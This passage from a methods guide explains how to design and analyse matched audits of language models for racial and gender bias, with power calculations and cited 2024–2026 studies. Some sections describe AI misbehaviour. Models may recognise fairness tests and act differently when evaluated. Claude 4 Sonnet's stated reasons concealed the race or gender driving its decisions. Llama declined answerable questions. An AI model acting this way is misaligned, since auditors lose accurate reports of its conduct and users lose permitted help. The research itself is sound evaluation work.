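Matched audits reduce noise by comparing two responses to the same base profile. The standard significance test for paired yes-or-no answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, those where the two answers differ. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,396 discordant pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 did not. If neither race had an advantage, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour the White name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is nearly 14 standard deviations above 698.

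With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The test doesn't show how precisely the audit measured the 2.12-point gap. With *n* pairs in all, here 24,024, the gap's standard error is

√[ b + c − (b − c)² / n ] / n

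which comes to 0.155 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43.

If the researchers had instead given White names to one set of 24,024 profiles and Black names to another, the standard error for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been 0.26 points, given that it accepted 91 percent of applicants. Pairing reduces the standard error more for a model that accepts about half of applicants, because its answers to unrelated profiles vary more. Qwen3.5 accepted 49 percent, and its standard error was 0.152 points with pairs but would have been 0.456 without them.

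The sample-size formulas have the same form as the one for counts. If *D* is the share of discordant pairs and *g* is the gap to detect,

pairs needed = 7.85 × D / g²

applications needed per group without pairing = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / g²

where *p* is the callback rate. The table applies them to four models from the audit, using each model's own callback rate and share of discordant pairs. The target is the same for every model, a gap of 2.12 points with 80 percent power, and the last two columns give numbers to the nearest hundred.

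| Model | Callback rate | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed | Needed per group, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 5.8% | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 5.6% | 1,000 | 8,700 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 11.7% | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 15.2% | 2,600 | 8,500 |

Smaller gaps quickly become expensive, because halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs. Detecting a half-point gap in Qwen3.5 would take about 17,400.

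The formulas also show that pairing saves data when fewer than about 2p(1 − p) of the pairs are discordant. That is the share expected if the two answers in a pair were unrelated, and at that share the two designs need the same number of applications. Consistent with this, Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson show in a chapter of *Audit Studies*, edited by Gaddis (2018), that for audits of human employers and landlords, an unpaired design always needs less data when more than half the pairs are discordant, and sometimes does even when most pairs agree. A model's answers are unlikely to differ that often when only a name changes, and pairing saves data for all four models in the table.

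The chapter's own experiment also illustrates how much harder it is to collect enough data from people. Pairs of testers applied to 300 employers, and one tester in each pair reported a past arrest. Employers called back only the tester who reported no arrest in 13 percent of cases and only the one who reported an arrest in 9 percent. The gap was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80 percent power would take about 1,080 employers.

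Testing a thousand pairs on a model may cost only a few dollars. Morla and colleagues put the price of 1,080 short requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20 in August 2026. The main difficulty in planning is that researchers don't know in advance what share of pairs will be discordant. They can estimate it with a pilot, then calculate the sample size with software such as Stata's *power pairedproportions*.

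*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models fail to mention, used between 766 and 2,500 pairs in its final tests. If 6 percent of pairs are discordant, the detection floor is 2.5 points with 766 pairs and 1.4 points with 2,500. The 52 biases it found ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, but only 35 had confidence intervals that excluded zero. This may be partly because the paper calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and probably made them too wide.

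### Names and profiles limit precision

A thousand pairs built from five names and twelve résumés provide less information about how a model treats a group than a thousand independent tests would, because the pairs reuse the same names and résumés. Suppose the effect of a name on a model's callback rate varies within each race, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If an auditor uses five names per race, the choice of names alone gives the estimated racial gap a standard error of √(2 × 2² / 5), or 1.3 percentage points. A million more requests with the same names wouldn't reduce this error, but using 40 names per race would reduce it to 0.45 points.

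The number of profiles imposes a similar limit. If a model favours one group for sales jobs and another for nursing jobs, the result of an audit with only a handful of profiles depends heavily on which jobs the researcher included.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove either limit. It makes a model's answers to the same request nearly identical, but the result still depends on which names and profiles the auditor chose. It also means that repeating a request adds almost no evidence, since a hundred identical answers amount to one observation.

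Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. In Morla and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B at zero temperature gave the same score to 97.3 percent of the inputs they repeated. Claude Haiku, whose temperature they couldn't control, gave the same score to only 34.8 percent. An auditor therefore needs to repeat some inputs to measure the noise, although repeats can't replace new names and profiles.

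The analysis has to reflect this structure. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this interval matches the simple one above to two decimal places, which suggests that results for pairs from the same posting were barely related. But they didn't resample the names, so the intervals apply to the specific names they used and may be too narrow for Black and White names in general.

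A regression can also estimate how much results vary between names and between profiles, and widen the interval accordingly. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this with five current models, 40 full names and 12 profiles for each of three kinds of decision. Results varied very little between names, and leaving out any one name or profile changed none of the main results by more than 0.02 standard deviations. The number of names probably didn't limit precision much in that audit, but the estimate of variation between names is rough because there were only five names for each combination of race and gender.

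Running only part of an audit to save money can leave the groups unmatched. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested two reworded instructions on a subset of their hiring files, their schedule happened to assign Black names to weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. Under one rewording, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations below White ones. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

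### Testing many groups and models

An audit of several models, groups and tasks produces many comparisons, and some will be significant by chance. If fourteen models had no racial gap and a researcher tested each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 51 percent, assuming independent tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For fourteen models, the threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.36 percent. The stricter threshold lowers power, so detecting GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap with 80 percent power takes about 1,800 pairs instead of 1,000.

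*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can increase the number of observations needed. With 100 paired observations, the smallest effect the audit can reliably detect in a single comparison is 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for all 666 possible comparisons among 37 models raises that threshold to 0.48, and lowering it to 0.28 again would take nearly three times as many observations. Changing a respondent's gender had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is below even the uncorrected threshold, so the paper treats that result only as a sign of the likely direction.

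The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results a study reports as significant. It suits an exploratory audit, where a few false leads are tolerable. If a single false accusation would do serious harm, Bonferroni is safer. Either way, the researcher should decide which tests to correct together before seeing the results, because leaving some out weakens the correction.

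### Comparing a range across six groups

Auditors sometimes compare many groups at once by subtracting the lowest group's score from the highest. This method can also lead them to mistake noise for bias, as Morla and colleagues discovered in an early draft of their paper on *AgentFairBench*.

The benchmark has 24 hiring profiles, 12 loan applications and 12 medical cases, with no demographic details except a name. The model receives each one in six separate requests, with names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. It gives a yes-or-no decision and a score, which for hiring runs from 0 to 100. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, with instructions such as to decide at once, to reason step by step or to imagine a debate between two reviewers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and three Claude models, repeated requests two or three times to measure noise, and collected 7,909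 decisions.

The early draft compared the range of each profile's six scores with the difference between two runs of the same request. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft interpreted as substantial disparity. But the range of six numbers is normally larger than the difference between two, even when all of them are noise. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by an average of 4.1.

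The proof works for any kind of random score. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most *x*. A value *x* lies within the range of *k* independent scores unless all of them are at or below it, which has probability F(x)^k, or all of them are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of *x* gives the expected range:

E[range of k scores] = ∫ [ 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k ] dx

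For scores that follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.128 standard deviations with two scores and 2.534 with six, a ratio of 2.25. Nearly all of the disparity in the early draft therefore came from comparing the range of six scores with the range of two.

The same thing happens with decisions. If a model says yes at random to 10 percent of applicants, two answers will differ 18 percent of the time, but six answers will include both a yes and a no 47 percent of the time.

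The remedy is to divide the range across six groups by the range expected from six noisy answers to the same request. A ratio of 1 then means the groups differ no more than repeated answers do. The researchers had 34 combinations of model, decision type and prompt, but excluded 11, all from Llama, because the model repeated its scores so exactly that there was little or no noise to divide by. The median ratio for the other 23 was 0.88.

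In 11 of the 23, the ratio was reliably below 1. If the names have no effect, the true ratio should be 1, so the noise estimates in those cases were probably too high. Overestimating the noise would make a real disparity harder to detect.

A range also ignores which group comes first or last, so it can miss a small advantage that recurs from profile to profile. To look for such an advantage, Morla and colleagues calculated each group's average score and measured the spread of the averages. They then shuffled the six labels within every profile 10,000 times to see how often chance produced as wide a spread. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the spread was significant in four of the 34 combinations. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group's.

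The number of significant results depends on the correction. The researchers' original plan would have given six, but it counted some overlapping data twice. A stricter method gives three.

Morla and colleagues also point out that White men came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later, which has a probability of 1 in 36, or 0.028, if every group is equally likely to come last. That figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because nobody had predicted that the group would be White men. The chance that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both halves is 1 in 6. The result is still worth testing again, as the researchers suggest.

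With 24 profiles and two repeats, the benchmark has 98 percent power to detect a group whose scores are shifted by 0.8 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, but only 66 percent for a shift of 0.5. For the smaller shift, the researchers recommend 36 profiles with three repeats, which gives 97 percent power in their simulation. Fifty profiles with two repeats do equally well with nearly the same number of requests. But the simulation assumes that a name has the same effect on every profile. If the effect varies, adding profiles increases power more than adding repeats.

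### When an audit finds no gap

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was small. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays that students wrote with a language model's help, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition. It found no significant difference with a neutral assistant, but the observed difference was 0.22 standard deviations, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 0.875. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take about 320 essays per gender. The paper rightly attributes the result to insufficient power rather than to an absence of bias.

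To show that a gap is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then tests whether the data rule out larger gaps in both directions. In the usual version, the result passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin.

Gao and colleagues' audit found no detectable racial gap for GPT-5.4 mini. Their counts give a gap of −0.14 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from about −0.43 to +0.15. An auditor could conclude that this gap was acceptably small if they had set a margin of one point in advance, but not if they had set a quarter of a point. Choosing the margin is both a statistical and an ethical judgement, because a one-point gap among 100,000 applicants amounts to 1,000 interviews.

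Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests in their experiment on question formats. They made 36 planned comparisons by race and gender, and none was significant after correction. They set the equivalence margins at the disparities reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale and 0.067 places in a ranking of four applicants.

Black job applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the test ruled out a gap of more than 0.084 points. The gap was also significantly different from zero before correction for multiple comparisons. These results are compatible because a gap can be real and still be smaller than the margin.

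The hiring rankings failed the test at first because the data could not rule out a gap of 0.174 places. The researchers then collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants, which lowered the limit to 0.052 places, within the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. For lending and medical triage, the detection floors for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the study can't rule out a disparity of the size in question in either setting.

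Researchers can also test an analysis by planting a disparity of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their medical rankings. Their analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. It estimated the 0.10 and 0.05 disparities at 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. The analysis therefore works for large disparities but is unreliable for those of about the size they wanted to rule out.

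Morla and colleagues also check their software on a simulated model that takes 25 points off the scores of Black women. This planted disparity is roughly ten times the largest gap among their significant results. Recovering it shows that the calculations work, but not that they would detect a gap of two or three points. To test that, an auditor has to plant a disparity about as small as the smallest one that would matter.

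## How the question format and test recognition change the result

An auditor can ask a model to rate one applicant, give a yes-or-no decision on one applicant, choose between two, or rank several, and the choice of format can change the result. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman more often, but they gave men and women nearly equal ratings when rating each résumé separately.

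### What each format does to a small preference

Ratings can hide small preferences because most scales are coarse. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had three chatbots rate the candidates in 200 pairs from 1 to 5, one candidate at a time. The descriptions in each pair used the same adjectives in a different order. Claude gave both candidates equal ratings in 77.5 percent of pairs, ChatGPT in 67.5 percent and Gemini in 39.5 percent. A tie may mean that the model has no preference, or that its preference is too weak to change the rating by a whole point.

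With yes-or-no decisions, the same bias can produce a larger or smaller gap in selection rates, depending on where the threshold falls. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and takes two points off for one group. If the cut-off is 60, and 4 percent of that group would score between 60 and 62 without the penalty, the group's selection rate falls by 4 percentage points. If the cut-off is 90, and only 0.5 percent would score between 90 and 92, the rate falls by half a percentage point.

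A forced choice between candidates can have the opposite effect and make a slight preference look large. If two files differ only in the name, a model with a very slight preference for one name may pick it every time. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found something similar in GPT-4, now an old model. The prompts were meant to give a particular candidate an even chance, but the rate at which GPT-4 chose that candidate was often close to 0% or 100%.

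The ranks of four applicants always add up to ten if there are no ties, so one group can move down only if another moves up. A low average rank therefore doesn't show whether the model penalised that group or favoured the others.

### Preference for the first candidate

When models compare candidates, the order in which the candidates are listed also affects the choice. In Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, the Manhattan Institute report mentioned earlier, 20 models chose the first-listed person for promotions, mortgages and other desirable outcomes 57.2 percent of the time. They chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time, so being first helped about as much as being a woman. Order had little or no effect when the models chose someone for a layoff or an eviction, so they were evidently not just repeating the first name they read.

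*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models tend to favour the first option when the options are strong and later ones when they are weak. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect of position once and subtract it from every later result.

Showing each pair in both orders lets an auditor separate the effect of the name from the effect of its position. Suppose a model picks the White name 62 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 56 percent, so the effect of the name is 6 points above an even split. The effect of being first is half the difference between the two figures, also 6 points. An auditor who always listed the White name first would report 62 percent and overstate the preference for White applicants.

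In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used tasks with a known right answer, models' choices moved towards the front of the list as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. A test with the option numbers reversed suggested that the order mattered more than the numbers. By contrast, *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that one model trained to match résumés to jobs appeared to prefer the first résumé largely because it was labelled "A". An auditor can separate the two effects by shuffling the labels independently of the order.

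### A reversal in charitable aid

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that differences in format explain why audits of the same models disagree. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and gave each claimant a name that suggested one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each set.

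When the models rated single appeals, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places below White claimants, equivalent to one place lost in about every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places below White claimants, though the interval for that estimate just included zero. There was no detectable difference between Black and White claimants in the rankings.

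The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and even for them the evidence is modest. The confidence interval for their rating advantage has a lower bound of 0.005. The interval for their ranking penalty implies a p-value of about 0.008, which would narrowly miss significance after a Bonferroni correction for the eight race and gender comparisons across the two formats.

Question format also can't explain all of the disagreement among past audits. In Lukk's own survey of them, some studies that showed models one candidate at a time found an advantage for women and minorities, while others with the same design found a penalty.

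When the models divided money, some sets were transparent, meaning that the appeals were identical except for the name. The median model split the money equally in every transparent set that varied race or gender. In disguised sets, where the claimants also had different stories, the median rate of equal splits was 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones, so Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias.

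Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, and noise makes such an average larger, just as it raises the distance scores used in representation counts. There is almost no noise when models split equally, but varying the stories adds some. Lukk rotated the stories among the groups, which cancels the average effect of each story but not every other source of variation. Disguised sets in which all the claimants belong to one group would show how large a gap to expect from noise alone.

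The reason people needed help affected how much they received far more than their race did. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked applications in sets of four. The primary test, fixed before any data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changes direction between ratings and rankings.

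They found no reversal. The rating gap and the ranking gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The yes-or-no decisions gave a far more precise estimate. The models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants overall, and Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction.

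The best evidence on rankings comes from the larger hiring sample and equivalence test described earlier, which ruled out a penalty of 0.067 places. The lending and triage samples were too small to rule one out.

However, the 0.067 margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the equivalence test compared Black applicants with White ones. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for Asian job applicants shows no sign of a reversal, but its interval runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. It is therefore still unclear whether the clearest reversal in Lukk's data also occurs in hiring.

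The two studies also had different rules about ties. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks, because a model forced to rank identical applications has to do so arbitrarily and may rank them by position. Lukk's prompt required a strict order. Few models broke that rule when the appeals differed, but a model that obeyed it might still have chosen arbitrarily between two appeals it considered equal. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that requiring a strict order may have caused part of the reversal.

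They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models. Black claimants again gained in ratings and Asian claimants again lost in rankings, but both intervals included zero. These results could reflect a real effect specific to the aid appeals, or chance.

Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 places higher. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the data can't establish that the position effect is really larger. Position did not distort the racial comparisons, because each group appeared in each position equally often.

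### When a model recognises the test

A model may treat people more equally when a prompt looks like a test of bias. To see how often models recognise such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. The other let the model answer in its own words.

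They used four kinds of set and also single profiles. The last column of the table shows how often the models gave all four applicants the same rank.

| What the model saw | Called a fairness test (multiple choice) | Called a fairness test (own words) | All tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile under names from four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One profile under names from one group, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
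| Four different profiles, four races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Four different profiles, one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| A single profile | 10–96%, depending on the model | 0% | n/a |

The models tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, as well as applicants of different races. If they had tied only the applicants of different races, they might have been hiding a racial preference. A model might tie applicants because it recognises a test, because applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same rank, or because the instructions allow ties. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models recognised a test in the same sets that had identical qualifications. The ties therefore don't show how the models would treat race when the applications differ.

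Lukk suggested that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, since the median model split the money equally in only 3 percent of transparent sets that varied the cause of the need. But a model can reasonably consider the cause relevant. A hobby is a better comparison because, like race, it should not affect the decision.

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate recognition. Models chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of the varied sets in which everyone belonged to the same group, so the list of answers seems to have suggested the idea. The open-ended figures may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Neither version of the question shows whether recognition affected the original ranking.

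An auditor can measure a preference without showing the model identical applications by varying the profiles. Suppose there is a strong, a good, a fair and a weak profile. In the first set, the strong profile gets a White name, the good one a Black name, the fair one a Hispanic name and the weak one an Asian name. In the next set, each group moves to the next profile, and after four sets every group has had every profile once. The auditor then compares the groups' average ranks. Rotating the list positions as well keeps any group from benefiting because it is always listed first. This method is less precise than using identical applications, because the differences between profiles leave less room for a name to change the ranking, so the auditor has to combine many sets.

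Sending one profile at a time also removes the obvious comparison, and no model described a single profile as a fairness test in its own words. This supports the earlier advice to send each version in its own request, if the real system also judges people one at a time. If the system ranks people, the auditor still needs to test rankings.

### Do open prompts avoid the problem?

One argument for representation counts is that a request for a story about an engineer doesn't look like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) provides some indirect support. It tested six open models, now outdated, on short prompts about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and in whether they gave an instruction or plain text to continue. The study measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".

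Mentioning gender greatly changed the pronouns in most models, and adding an instruction usually changed them less. Both changes made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Making gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests shifted the scores and sometimes reversed their direction.

These results suggest that a story prompt that doesn't mention gender is less likely to trigger special behaviour than a form with a gender field, like the one van der Linden and colleagues used for their worker profiles. But leaving gender out may not prevent this behaviour entirely. Occupations are a standard subject of bias tests, and a model may have learned to write about them differently for that reason.

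The models may simply have learned that "they" is common in text that discusses gendered pronouns, and Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models recognized the test. Asking models what a set of story prompts was for, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with applications, would check for recognition more directly.

Test recognition matters only if the model behaves differently in the test than in ordinary use. If post-training has led the model to write more women into its stories about engineers in general, a count will correctly measure what readers get, even if developers made the change to do well on bias tests. The count is misleading if the model writes more women only when the prompt looks like a test.

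### Adding the employer's instructions

Most audits use short, plain prompts, while an employer's prompt might describe the company and how selective it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such details matter. It used real résumés from information technology and several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

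With the plain prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture. When the models had to answer only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. In Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in the main results was about 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black applicants and women.

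With the Meta description, the gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasons before the decision, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. That instruction can change which applications are close calls, and so which decisions a name can change. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under this rule, so the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

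The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it left gaps of about the same size. Every prompt also contained an instruction against discrimination, so the experiment can't show how the models would react to the company details without that instruction.

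Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts gave no company details, and most of their models answered without reasoning, so their null result doesn't rule out gaps like these in a deployed hiring system. The older results also don't show that current models still have such gaps. An employer can check for them by running the audit with its own prompt.

### When the provider changes the model

Even an audit of the exact system in use can become outdated, because the model's provider may change or withdraw it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured this with 248,400 requests over 13 months. Models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders' names suggested different genders and origins, and their universities were either elite or less prestigious.

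Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, so Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts again.

The model's overall pattern of preferences had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. But no single change was significant after correction when the analysis treated the names as a sample of possible names. A third run five weeks later gave results much closer to the second, which suggests that ordinary variation doesn't explain all of the change over the year. Facchini can't tell what OpenAI changed, and the 2025 data don't record which model answered.

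The main preference was for an elite education, which is not a protected trait and may be a legitimate consideration for an investor. It appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers. The direction of a bias found in one model may therefore persist in later models, even if its size changes.

A bias can also change form from one model version to the next. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the advantage for elite founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts funded founders received would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

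New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but no provider Facchini examined promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could check the promise, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months' notice and gave three. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 in October 2026 and announced this in its changelog, but the model's responses contained no sign of the switch.

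### What to vary and report

An auditor should begin with the format, instructions and settings that the real system uses, then repeat part of the audit in at least one other format. If the system ranks people, the second format might be a rating of each person alone. The report should give the gap, the share of applicants accepted and the share of ties separately for each format, because pooling the formats could hide a gap that reverses between them.

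When a model compares several people, each group should appear in every position equally often, and the report should include the size of the position effect. Two control sets are also worth including. Varied profiles from a single group show how large a gap arises by chance. Identical profiles with different hobbies show whether the model declares a tie whenever the only difference is irrelevant, or only when that difference is race or gender.

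An auditor who asks models what the requests are for should use an open-ended question in a separate session. The auditor should also ask the same question about the control sets, because a model that calls every set a fairness test has not shown that it can tell the audit from other requests.

The report should also give the audit dates, the full prompts, the name of the model requested and, if the provider supplies it, the name of the model that answered. To detect later changes, the auditor can keep a small fixed set of prompts and run it twice at the start to measure ordinary variation. The auditor should then rerun the set whenever the provider announces a change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. A shift clearly larger than the initial variation is a reason to repeat the full audit.

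## Whether counts and associations predict a model's decisions

Representation counts and association tests require fewer resources than matched audits. Treating a bad result on either as a warning of discrimination assumes that a model which portrays groups unequally, or links them with different traits, will also treat them unequally when it makes decisions.

A measurement has predictive validity if it correctly predicts a related one. For a bias test, this means that models with worse scores should have larger audit gaps, so that a buyer could use the test to choose between them, or at least that the test should show which groups a particular model will treat worse. Finding bias in a model that also makes biased decisions isn't enough, since most models look biased on some test.

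Much more research has examined whether a model's associations predict its decisions than whether its representation counts do. Each question needs its own evidence, because a developer can change who appears in a model's stories without changing what the model associates with each group.

### Association scores in older models

The earliest studies concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. An association test on embeddings might check whether "she" is closer than "he" to the names of certain jobs. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues compared scores from such tests with bias in programs that used the embeddings to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun referred to. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, they compared hundreds of trained models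 and found no correlation that held across settings.

Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 with 19 language models, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) cite both studies as finding no correlation between bias measured in a model and bias in its applications, though they describe this line of work in a footnote as having found a weak one. They knew of no study showing a clear relationship between the two in models that generate text. Of the 90 bias tests they reviewed, 61 examined only an underlying model, without any particular use of it.

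Different bias tests can also rank the same models differently. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three common methods, using the same nationalities in each. Llama 3.1 8B came last on a multiple-choice test and second when another language model judged its answers for bias. One likely reason is that Llama often declined to answer, even when the passage contained the answer, and the multiple-choice test counts that as wrong. If three tests produce three different rankings, at most one can match the ranking of the models by audit gap.

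### Choosing the least biased model

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether someone could use abstract bias tests to choose a model for writing. They calculated three bias scores for each of seven older models: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

The first score came from sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The researchers asked the models whom the pronoun referred to, and measured how much more probable the right answer was when the sentence matched a gender stereotype than when it reversed one. For the other two scores, they gave the models fragments such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. One score was the average lean towards male words across 40 occupations, and the other was the average distance from an even split.

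They then had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short passages for people learning English. Each Llama 2 model wrote 30 texts per occupation for each task, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. The researchers classified each text as male or female according to which gender's pronouns were more common in it, and calculated equivalents of the three scores.

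Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle size was the least biased on all three abstract scores, but in only two of the nine combinations of writing task and score. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

Nine related comparisons can't prove that the abstract tests are useless. If the tests picked the least biased model size half the time, they would be right in two or fewer of nine independent comparisons about 9 percent of the time. But tests that reliably picked the least biased size would almost never do so badly.

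This experiment tested whether associations predict representation counts, which the writing tasks measure. None of the models made a decision about anyone. The experiment also provides evidence about counts, because the three writing tasks didn't rank the models the same way either. For example, the middle-sized Llama 2 had the smallest lean in bedtime stories but not in user profiles or language exercises. Sampling error probably isn't the main reason, unless the models were nearly tied. With up to 1,200 texts per task, the standard error of a Llama 2 model's average lean was at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

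The genders a model gives characters in bedtime stories are therefore a poor guide to the genders it gives people in user profiles, even for the same jobs. Decisions about real applicants differ from bedtime stories even more than user profiles do.

Lum and colleagues also note that the two kinds of measurement can be very similar. Tallying thousands of a model's completions of "accountant is" would give nearly the same result as the association test. It would also have the same weakness, because few people use a model to complete two-word fragments.

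### Chilean surnames and application scores

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, from August 2026, tests the link between associations and decisions in much newer models. In Santiago, surnames indicate social class, and people with certain surnames are concentrated in wealthy districts. The study used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones, and ten rare ones to check whether models were responding to status or just to unfamiliar names.

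The study measured associations by having eight models divide 100 points among universities of different prestige, and another 100 among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. The association score is the average number of points a model gave to the high-status options.

In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. They scored each application with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a fixed formula determined the score it deserved.

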